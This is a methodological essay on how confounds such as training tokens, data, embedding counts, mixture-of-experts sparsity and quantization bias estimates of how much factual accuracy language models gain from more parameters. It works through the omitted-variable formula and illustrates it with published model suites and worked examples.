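# Confounds in comparing language models across parameter scales

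## What a knowledge scaling claim says and how confounds bias it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its parameter count, written N, is the number of its learned weights and the usual measure of its size. Researchers compare models that range from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion, and the larger ones tend to answer more factual questions correctly without looking anything up. Many papers express this tendency as the percentage points of accuracy gained for each tenfold increase in parameters. But models of different sizes usually also differ in what text they were trained on, how long they were trained, and how they were tuned afterwards. Any such factor that varies with parameter count and also affects accuracy is a confound, and a researcher who leaves it out will attribute its effect to size.

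Li (2026) reports a typical result in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Li tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 questions ranging from common knowledge to the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count rose 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters and accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used a quite different test and also found that scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. They asked 16 models from four families to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references for being real and relevant.

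Those 15.9 points can be attributed to size only if nearly everything else that affects an answer is equal, including the training text, the amount of it, the training procedure, the later tuning and the way the question is asked. Li acknowledges that the calibration assumes broadly similar training across models. Smith and colleagues list as a limitation that size and data quality vary together across model generations. They also found that models with the same parameter count, such as the 8-billion versions of Llama and Qwen3, could differ by as much as 0.23 on a score from 0 to 1. In three of their four families, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about the same amount, 0.22 to 0.24.

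### What developers vary

Most of a model's training is pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text, split into word pieces called tokens, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, and D divided by N is the number of tokens per parameter. Developers track progress by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better.

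Pretraining costs more as N or D grows. Pretraining a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) takes this approximation from earlier work. For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A developer could use the same compute to train a model half the size on twice as many tokens.

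A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. Most models the public uses are post-trained, meaning the developer has trained the base model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason at length. Developers usually release several sizes of a model together under one name and generation, and such a set is called a model family.

Choices about training data can outweigh model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, note that Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored OpenAI's GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and used more training compute. They attribute the result to more training tokens and better data filtering. A comparison of only these two models would wrongly suggest that accuracy falls with size.

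### Bits, accuracy and loss

"Knowledge" in a scaling claim can mean three different quantities, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

The most literal measure of a model's knowledge is the number of bits of fact it stores. To measure this, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models from scratch on nothing else. They drew the attributes at random so that a model could not guess them from general knowledge, which let them calculate from its performance the minimum number of bits it stored. With 1,000 exposures to each fact (the number of times the model sees it in training), models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1. So at a given number of exposures, a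 model with ten times the parameters stores about ten times as many bits.

Accuracy cannot behave like that, since it stops at 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li point to a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model that scored 63.6% on a test of world knowledge where the 7-billion one scored 48.9%. These scores don't establish that the larger model holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge, because the accuracy a model gets from a given stock of facts depends on which facts the questions cover. In Li's data, accuracy rose 7.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters in the easiest of seven tiers of obscurity, 29.7 in the fourth, and 2.2 in the most obscure. The headline figure of 15.9 comes from weighting all seven tiers equally. Li also sorted questions into tiers by which of six progressively more capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one missed. Dropping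 those questions by itself favours an upward trend.

Loss is further still from knowledge. It is an average over every token, and only some tokens state facts. As Allen-Zhu and Li note, a model can lower its loss by doing much better on easy text and slightly worse on hard text, or by reasoning well while storing little. Between the loss and a multiple-choice score there are also several steps of calculation, which Schaeffer and colleagues traced one at a time:

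1. Start from the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Turn it into a plain probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, so that the options sum to one.
4. Count the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

On a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had scores that correlated above 0.75 with training compute at the first step. After the third step, only about 40% did, because the score then also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate as models grow. The fourth step weakened the correlation further.

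The relation between loss and test results also depends on the training text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The whole curve moved substantially when the pretraining data changed but hardly moved when the model's size changed. Two models from different developers can therefore have the same loss on general text and still score differently on a test, and a smooth fall in loss with N does not establish how many points accuracy rises.

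### The omitted-variable formula

How far can a confound push the figure? For a straight-line fit there is an exact answer. Take training tokens as the confound and suppose that accuracy really follows

accuracy = a + b · log N + c · log D

with logarithms to base 10. Then b is the gain in points from ten times the parameters at a fixed number of tokens, and c is the gain from ten times the tokens at a fixed size. (Real accuracy flattens out near zero and near its ceiling, so this can only hold over a middle range.) Now suppose that a researcher leaves out D and fits accuracy on log N alone. The models in the sample have some relation between tokens and size, and a second straight line describes it:

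log D = d + δ · log N + v

Here δ is the slope of log D on log N, and v is whatever is left over for each model, which by construction has no correlation with log N. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

accuracy = (a + c · d) + (b + c · δ) · log N + c · v

A researcher trying to estimate b instead gets b + c · δ. Econometricians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as the product of two coefficients, the omitted variable's effect and its slope on the included variable. David Cox named the result Cochran's formula after a 1938 paper, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The bias disappears only if tokens do not affect accuracy (c = 0) or do not rise or fall with size (δ = 0).

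To illustrate the range, suppose b is 10 points per tenfold increase, c is 8, and three developers each train one model with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion.

| Token policy | Tokens, 1B model | Tokens, 10B model | δ | Fitted slope (points per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0 | 10 |
| Equal tokens per parameter (20) | 20 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 18 |
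| More tokens for the small model | 3.2 trillion | 1 trillion | −0.5 | 6 |

Size does exactly the same work in all three rows, and yet one developer would report three times the slope of another.

All three patterns exist among released models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, so δ is zero. The seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so δ is one. Both developers used the same text collection, the Pile, so a reader who checked that the data matched could still miss this difference. In the OLMo family, the 1-billion model trained on 3 trillion tokens and the two 7-billion models on 2 to 2.5 trillion, which puts δ between about −0.1 and −0.2. With the invented b and c, the fitted slope would be 8.3 to 9.3 points instead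 of 10.

A good fit doesn't rule out a biased slope. In the second row, tokens follow size exactly, so v is zero for every model, all the points lie on the line, and R² is 1, yet the slope is still 8 points too high. The scatter around the line depends on v, and its slope depends on δ. Li argues that developers' different choices of data and tuning add scatter without changing the slope. This is true if those choices are uncorrelated with size across the 93 models, but an R² of 0.91 can't show whether they are.

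Adding log D to the regression removes this bias as long as D varies at a given N. If every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, log D is log N plus a constant, and no regression can divide the 18 points into 10 and 8. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that formulas for loss have nearly the same problem. They checked 24 published sets of training runs used to fit loss to both N and D, and 13 had too narrow a range of tokens per parameter to pass their test for separating the two effects well.

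Tokens are only one confound, and when several factors are omitted, their biases add. Each contributes its own effect times its own slope on log N. The estimated slope rises if larger models also get cleaner text and falls if they refuse more questions. These biases may cancel, in which case the published figure is right by luck. The formula applies to the particular models being compared as well as to an ideal population, so in a family of three sizes, any δ among those three biases the slope, even if the developer had no policy of varying the factor with size.

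The figure of 18 is right for someone who plans to train a model ten times larger on ten times the tokens. It is also good enough for prediction, as long as the pattern stays the same. Li wanted to run the line backwards and estimate the sizes of commercial models from their accuracy. The line doesn't have to isolate the effect of size for this, provided that commercial developers matched tokens and data to size in the same way as the open ones. It is wrong, however, to read 18 as the gain from parameters alone.

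### Confounds, interactions and mediators

Adjusting for every observed factor does not solve the problem either, because a factor can be related to model size without being a confound.

An interaction occurs when the effect of model size depends on another factor, such as the training data. Suppose that training on better-filtered text adds 2 points to a small model's accuracy and 6 points to that of a model ten times larger. If the larger model gains 10 points over the smaller on the ordinary text, it gains 14 on the filtered text. Both figures are correct, and no adjustment will reduce them to one, so an honest report gives the slope for each kind of text.

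Whether an interaction shows up can depend on the unit of measurement. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures and 2 bits at 1,000. The extra exposures therefore add 1 billion bits to a 1-billion-parameter model and 10 billion bits to a 10-billion-parameter model, which is a strong interaction between exposure and size. On a logarithmic scale there is no interaction, because both models' totals double. An interaction in bits also need not appear in accuracy, which is measured on a different scale. Smith and colleagues saw little sign of an interaction between family and size. Developers' choices seemed to raise or lower a family's whole line without changing its slope. Their evidence is three similar slopes and one outlier, from families of three to six models each, which is enough to rule out large interactions among those three families but not much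 more.

A mediator is a variable that size changes and through which size affects accuracy. Pretraining loss is the clearest example. With the same text and the same number of tokens, a larger model reaches a lower loss, and a model with a lower loss answers more questions correctly. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at intervals. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered from memory, accuracy plotted against loss fell on a single curve for all three sizes. At a loss of about 2.0, the larger and smaller models had indistinguishable scores. A regression of accuracy on both size and loss would then give size a coefficient near zero, because controlling for loss removes the effect that size has through it. It would be a mistake to conclude from that coefficient that parameters do nothing for knowledge.

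Researchers disagree about whether model size affects performance only through pre-training loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three sets of artificially generated text. It scored the models by training a simple classifier on their internal states. Du and colleagues used ordinary text and question answering, which are closer to factual recall, so their result deserves more weight here. The dispute hardly affects the choice of controls, because a study of the total effect of size should not control for loss in either case.

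Token counts are harder to classify. A developer who follows a rule such as 20 tokens per parameter chooses the token count D based on the parameter count N, so in that sense size does cause the extra tokens. Whether a researcher should hold D fixed depends on if the question is about the effect of additional weights or about how developers' larger products behave, and many papers never state which they mean.

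### Three ways to compare sizes

The cleanest design is the matched suite, in which one team trains models of several sizes on the same data, for the same number of tokens, with the same procedure. Pythia is the best-known example. This design sets δ to zero for both tokens and data, so no adjustment is needed afterwards. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, built a Chinese suite with five sizes from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. They studied how well models predict the time people spend on each word, and they wanted a suite because earlier studies outside English had often mixed models with different data and architectures, which made it impossible to separate the effect of size from the effects of those differences.

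Suites are affordable only at small scales. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on two data-centre graphics processors, but a dense model of 1.6 trillion parameters, the top of Li's range, would take about 130 times the compute of the largest Pythia model on the same 300 billion tokens. A suite also represents only one training recipe, so it cannot show whether the slope would differ if the models were trained on other text. Matching the models does not make the test representative either. In the Chinese study, larger models predicted reading times better in one collection of eye-tracking data and worse in another.

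Comparing models within one released family requires only testing them. The sizes usually share an architecture, similar data and similar post-training, which removes much of the variation between developers. Some differences remain, as OLMo's token counts show. Families are also small, so one model can strongly affect the fitted slope. Smith and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen3 and fitted a slope of 0.37, well above the 0.22 to 0.24 of the other families. They attribute the difference to the smallest model, which scored close to zero and made the fitted line steeper.

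Where a developer has released checkpoints, researchers can compare models of different sizes at equal token counts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this in a study of models' internals. Size was confounded with token count and training recipe across families, so the researchers compared checkpoints from the same training step within one family, where every size processed about 2 million tokens per step. The relation they were studying between size and the models' internals still held once the models had seen about 50 billion tokens. But developers lower the learning rate during a run on a schedule that suits its planned length, so a checkpoint from the middle is not quite the model that a shorter run would have produced. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 further models from scratch, each with a schedule fitted to its own token count.

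In an observational comparison, such as Li's of 93 models, the researcher tests models that others trained, usually from many families, and controls only the test. No other design covers a range as wide as 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, but this one also leaves the most uncontrolled. The researcher can add whatever developers have disclosed to the regression, but disclosure is patchy, and δ can't be calculated without token counts. Scientific papers are not much better than product announcements in this respect. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit.

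For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models with public N and D, recorded details of their architecture and data, and trained a program to predict their benchmark scores. Adding these details to N and D cut the prediction error by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark, and by 11 to 14% on MMLU. The details therefore help predict scores, but this doesn't show that the slope on size was biased, because the details would also have to vary with size. Liu and colleagues state that their associations are not causal effects. To test two of them, concerning the shares of code and web pages in the training text, they pretrained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures, and the results largely agreed with the predictions.

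## What counts as the size of a model

A model can have several parameter counts (N). Some developers leave out the embedding tables, and some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so N can be the total or the number used per token. None of these counts reflects how precisely the weights are stored. In a regression of accuracy on log N, switching from one count to another moves the models along the horizontal axis and changes the slope, even though their answers stay the same.

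### Embedding parameters

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. After its last layer, it uses a table of the same shape to turn its final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. The weights in these tables are the embedding parameters. Some models save space by using one table for both steps.

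Call the vocabulary size V, the length of each list d (the model's width) and the number of layers L. Two separate tables hold 2Vd weights, and in a standard design the layers hold about 12Ld². The embedding share of the total is then

2Vd / (2Vd + 12Ld²) = V / (V + 6Ld)

Developers usually keep the same vocabulary across a model family while increasing the number of layers and the width, so embeddings make up a large share of the parameters in small models, and that share shrinks as the models grow.

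The Pythia suite is a good illustration because every model in it has separate input and output embedding tables. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the non-embedding parameter counts, and EleutherAI, which trained the suite, gives the exact totals in its model card for *Pythia-70M*.

| Model | Total (millions) | Non-embedding (millions) | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
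| Pythia-70M | 70.4 | 18.9 | 73% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3 | 85.1 | 48% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8 | 805.7 | 20% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6,857.3 | 6,444.2 | 6% |
| Pythia-12B | 11,846.1 | 11,327.0 | 4% |

The largest model in the suite has 168 times the total parameters of the smallest but 599 times the non-embedding parameters, which is a range of 2.23 or 2.78 orders of magnitude. If accuracy rose by 30 points from the smallest model to the largest, the slope would be 13.5 points per tenfold increase in total parameters and 10.8 points per tenfold increase in non-embedding parameters.

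The choice of parameter count also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose accuracy rises by exactly 10 points for every tenfold increase in non-embedding parameters. Plotted against total parameters, the same scores rise at a rate of 18 points per tenfold increase between the two smallest models and 10.3 between the two largest. A reader could easily mistake this slowdown for diminishing returns to size. Starting the comparison at 1 billion parameters reduces the gap between the overall slopes for the two counts from 25% to 7%.

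Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses but name the Pythia models by their total counts. EleutherAI switched the names to total counts in January 2023, to match other suites and to reflect how much memory the models take up, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. Pythia-19M became Pythia-70M, and Pythia-13B became Pythia-12B. The group also replaced one model after finding that a typo had made it smaller than intended. The download page for Pythia-70M still displays an automatic count of 95.6 million. The excess matches six stored attention masks of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, one per layer, which are constants rather than learned weights.

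Across families, vocabulary size becomes a confound of its own. The small models that Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. At a width of 2,048, one table takes 66 million weights at the low end of that range and 537 million at the high end. (Embedding counts also play a part in the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws.)

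### Total and active parameters

In each layer of a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, a block that holds most of the layer's weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks per layer, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure:

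1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a learned matrix, which gives one score sᵢ per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest.
3. It turns the kept scores into weights that sum to one, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the kept experts.
4. Only those k experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gᵢ.

The total parameter count includes every expert. The active count includes only the weights that one token uses, and it largely determines the computation per token. The two can differ widely. LFM2-8B-A1B, one of the models Singh and colleagues tested, stores 8.3 billion parameters and activates about 1.5 billion, a difference of 0.74 orders of magnitude. The line that Li fitted to 93 models has a slope of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so using one count instead of the other would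 change the predicted accuracy by about 12 points.

*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) shows that matching models on total rather than active parameters can change which one performs better. Wael trained a mixture model with 21.06 million total and 14.77 million active parameters on simple children's stories, along with two dense models, one matched to each count. The mixture model reached a loss of 1.579, better than the dense model with the same active count (1.655) but slightly worse than the one with the same total (1.561). However, embeddings make up over half of both dense models, which are wider than the mixture model and so have larger embedding tables. At equal totals, the mixture model has 13.4 million non-embedding parameters and the dense one 9.5 million, so matching the models on one count leaves them mismatched on another.

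Loss on children's stories is also a poor measure of factual recall. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on recall. They trained dense and mixture models on invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book from which each model could recite more than 90% of the numbers it was asked for. Mixture models matched dense models with the same total parameter count, regardless of their active count, even when the router chose only 2 of 64 experts. One mixture model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times that many parameters.

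Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text and tested them on five sets of world-knowledge questions. The two kinds of model scored about the same when they had the same total number of non-embedding parameters. Both were unusually well prepared for the test, because their training text included Wikipedia and the training questions from the same benchmarks.

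Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and trained every model on 125 billion tokens. With the number of active parameters fixed, more experts steadily improved accuracy on TriviaQA. This shows that extra experts help recall, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim by Jelassi and colleagues that a weight in an expert is worth as much as a weight in a dense model.

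Allen-Zhu and Li used imaginary biographies to compare how much mixture-of-experts and dense models store per parameter. As Singh and colleagues recount, dense models stored 1.3 times as many bits per parameter as models with 32 experts after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times as many after 100. The mixture models used 8.8% of their weights for each token, so the gap would have been about elevenfold if only active weights mattered. Total parameter count is therefore the better measure for recall, though it modestly overstates the capacity of mixture models. Li likewise found that total count fits accuracy on obscure facts better than active count does.

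Models matched on total parameters can still differ in how many tokens they are trained on. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixture and dense models with equal total parameters and equal training compute. A mixture model uses less compute per token, so it can process more tokens with the same compute. Their 2-billion-parameter mixture model with 20% of its weights active beat the dense model, but it needed 4.6 times as much data. When they made 7-billion-parameter mixture models repeat a smaller dataset instead, the MMLU score fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. Reasoning scores fell much less overall. So two mixture models with the same total parameters, active parameters and compute can still differ in knowledge because one was trained on more distinct text.

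### Why reasoning can follow a different count

A counting argument explains why recall should depend on total parameters. Suppose a model has to memorize n arbitrary yes-or-no labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign them, and a model with W weights of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) settings, so it can learn every assignment only if cW ≥ n. W includes all the weights, even those not used to process a given token.

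Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer mixture-of-experts model can come close to this bound while using few of its parameters for each input. The router divides the n examples among K experts, so each expert memorizes only about n/K of them. With a suitable K, the number of active parameters can be as low as about √(nm), where m is the width, while a dense model needs about n parameters and uses all of them for every input.

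Reasoning problems may require a model to combine many pieces of the input at once. Jelassi and colleagues analyse one such problem, deciding whether a network of points contains a two-step path between two given points. In a one-layer model, attention condenses the input into a list of numbers, whose length depends on the model's width, before an expert processes it. If the list is too short to carry the necessary information, adding experts cannot restore it. At the same total parameter count, a model with K experts is narrower than a dense one by a factor of √K, so with enough experts it must fail where the dense model succeeds.

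The experimental results are consistent with the proof, although it covers only a single layer and real models have dozens. When Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to find shortest paths in 50-point networks, accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little. Their mixture-of-experts models also did worse than dense models of equal total size on mathematics and common-sense questions.

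Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts beyond a certain number lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though the pretraining loss kept improving. Accuracy peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. They suggest that reasoning needs more computation per token, and that with a fixed amount of text, each additional expert leaves less training data for the others. Neither reinforcement learning nor taking the most common of 128 sampled answers removed the decline.

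A mixture-of-experts model has no single dense equivalent. It may match a large dense model on trivia and a much smaller one on mathematics. Exams such as MMLU require both skills, so when they are used to measure knowledge, total parameters alone may not rank mixture models correctly.

### Numerical precision

The counting argument has a second factor, c, the number of bits per weight. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. Quantization reduces this after training by rounding each weight to one of a few levels (16 for 4 bits, 4 for 2 bits), with a separate scale for each block of weights. The parameter count stays the same, but rounding errors disturb what the weights encode.

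Up to a point, quantizing a model doesn't reduce how much factual knowledge it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after quantization to 8-bit precision. Singh and colleagues report that, in the same work, capacity fell to about 0.7 bits per parameter at 4-bit precision. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision holds about as much as a 2.45-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision.

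A researcher can use a quantized model without meaning to. Ollama, a popular program for running models on home computers, downloads a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by default. A researcher short of memory may also quantize only the largest models, which puts those models at a disadvantage and makes the benefit of scale look smaller. Quantizing every model to the same precision doesn't solve the problem, because small models tend to lose more performance.

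Singh and colleagues asked 27 released models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, to define 429 rare English words. They tested each model with its weights stored at several precisions, down to about 2.6 bits per weight. In five of the six families with several sizes, the largest model lost a smaller share of its correct definitions at reduced precision than the smallest did. In the exception, Ministral-3, both models lost hardly any, and their losses differed by less than half a percentage point.

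Their accuracy figures show how this affects a slope. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of the five families that have 2-bit versions of both.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before | Accuracy at 2-bit | Slope before | Slope at 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1.2, 3.2 | 82%, 89% | 32%, 77% | 16 | 106 |
| LFM2 | 0.7, 8.3 | 69%, 88% | 40%, 80% | 18 | 37 |
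| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 7.6 | 68%, 90% | 54%, 87% | 19 | 28 |
| Gemma-2 | 2.6, 9.2 | 89%, 89% | 81%, 87% | 0 | 11 |
| Ministral-3 | 3.0, 14.0 | 92%, 96% | 90%, 94% | 6 | 6 |

Slopes are in points per tenfold increase in total parameters. In the Llama family, quantization alone multiplies the slope by more than six. The largest LFM2 model is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.5 billion active parameters, so plotting that family by active instead of total parameters would raise its pre-quantization slope from 18 to 57.

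These families are not matched suites, and Singh and colleagues note that nobody outside the developers knows how training data varied with size. Losses within a family can also be erratic. At 2-bit, Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 20% of its correct definitions, the 1.5B model lost 67%, and the 3B model produced only gibberish. The supplier also matters, since Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% in one supplier's version and 44% in another's. The larger models started near 90%, so harder words might have revealed losses that this list missed.

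Defining words also differs from recalling facts about the world. Most of the smaller models lost rarer words more often, which fits the idea that they store rarely seen knowledge less securely. But Wu and colleagues (2026), whom Singh and colleagues cite, found that compressed models of 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more on questions about popular subjects than on obscure ones. The practical risk at 4 bits looks small for models with at least a billion parameters, since none of those among the 27 showed a significant loss in the standard 4-bit version. This is a milder result than Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity figure would suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li packed their models with random facts, whereas released models may have spare capacity. The format that Singh and colleagues tested also keeps the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

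### What to report

A paper on size and knowledge should give the exact total and non-embedding parameter counts of every model, along with its vocabulary size and whether it uses one embedding table or two. For mixture-of-experts models, it should also give the active parameter count, the number of experts per layer and the number each token uses. It should report the bits per weight used in testing and identify the exact model file, since versions of the same model from different suppliers can perform differently.

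For factual recall, total non-embedding parameters are the most defensible main axis, because the controlled comparison of dense and mixture models used them. Researchers should then refit the slope using the other measures of size. If the slopes differ by more than their margins of error, researchers need to specify which measure their claim concerns. For dense models above a billion parameters, all tested at 16 bits, the slopes will usually be close, and researchers can report that in a sentence.

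## Training every size on the same data

Training text is the most serious confound in any claim about size and knowledge, because a model answering from memory can recall only what that text stated, however many parameters it has. More parameters can, though, help a model retain facts that the text rarely mentions. If a developer trains the larger models in a family on text that covers more facts or repeats them more often, the benefit will look like an effect of size. Outsiders usually cannot check for this, because few developers publish their training text.

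### Fact frequency

Much of the later work on this problem builds on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). They estimated how many training documents were relevant to each question in two large question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To do this, they used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches them to entries in a database.

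1. They ran the linker over every document in five public corpora and recorded which people, places and things each one mentioned. This took three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. They ran it over each question and its accepted answers. A question about the city of Dante's birth yields the pair Dante and Florence.
3. They counted the documents that mention both members of the pair.

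The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. They also dropped questions with a count of zero, assuming the linker had failed, which will have removed some questions whose answers the corpus lacked.

Even so, accuracy closely tracked the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

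Questions about rare facts seem, if anything, easier rather than harder once the reader has the relevant text. Human annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when Kandpal and colleagues gave them a paragraph containing the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested causation. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on the others, which the original model mostly couldn't answer either. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably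 explains a little of the drop. Deleting an equal number of unrelated documents from the first model's corpus would have made the comparison cleaner.

The study also compared the five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts for TriviaQA questions, so a fact that is common in one corpus tends to be common in the others. This is only slightly reassuring for comparisons between models from different developers. If one corpus states every fact twice as often as another, their rank correlation is perfect, but a model trained on the first would still recall more.

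Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents (their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example). They fitted a line to the accuracy of existing BLOOM models and extended it to human performance. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.98, but it extends almost seven orders of magnitude past the largest model. It also assumes that the training text stays the same, and better text can produce much of the same improvement without adding parameters.

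### Pythia and other matched suites

Comparing models of different sizes is riskier than comparing common and rare facts within one model, which is safe because the training text is the same for both. Biderman and colleagues point out that the GPT-Neo models, one of the two main families in Kandpal and colleagues' study, were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders. Biderman's group built Pythia to remove such differences. All eight sizes trained on the same documents in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The group released 154 checkpoints of each model and tools that reconstruct exactly which text went into each step.

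With those tools, Biderman and colleagues could repeat the TriviaQA analysis, counting only the text each checkpoint had already processed. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to rise with fact frequency after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly showed no such relation, because they answered few questions correctly however often the facts appeared. Size and frequency therefore interacted, since all the models trained on the same data but the larger ones gained most on the common facts. Pythia's accuracy would therefore rise more steeply with size on a test of common facts than on a test of rare ones.

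Training on the same data also requires using the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was roughly 100 gigabytes of text with a tokenizer that treats every byte as a token, and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. Two model families with equal token counts can thus differ more than fourfold in the amount of text they processed. All Pythia sizes share one tokenizer, so the problem doesn't arise within that suite.

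Whether the shared order matters is a matter of dispute. Biderman and colleagues gave the 12-billion model the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. The passages that it had memorized were spread evenly over the run, which suggests that order has little effect. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same suite. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

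effect of training on a passage = (change in the passage's log-probability) − (change in the log-probability of unseen text over the same steps)

The subtraction removes the improvement that any text would show as the model gets better. By this measure, the models best memorized the text from the end of the first pass through the data, and they showed no detectable memorization of much of the earlier text. Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorization. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the difference in metrics may explain the disagreement. Their measure deserves more weight here because it detects partial learning that an all-or-nothing test of 32 tokens would miss. However, it measures memorization of particular passages, and a corpus usually states a well-known fact in many places. Still, a developer who puts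 fact-rich text at the end of training for some sizes but not others could create a difference in recall even if the total text were identical.

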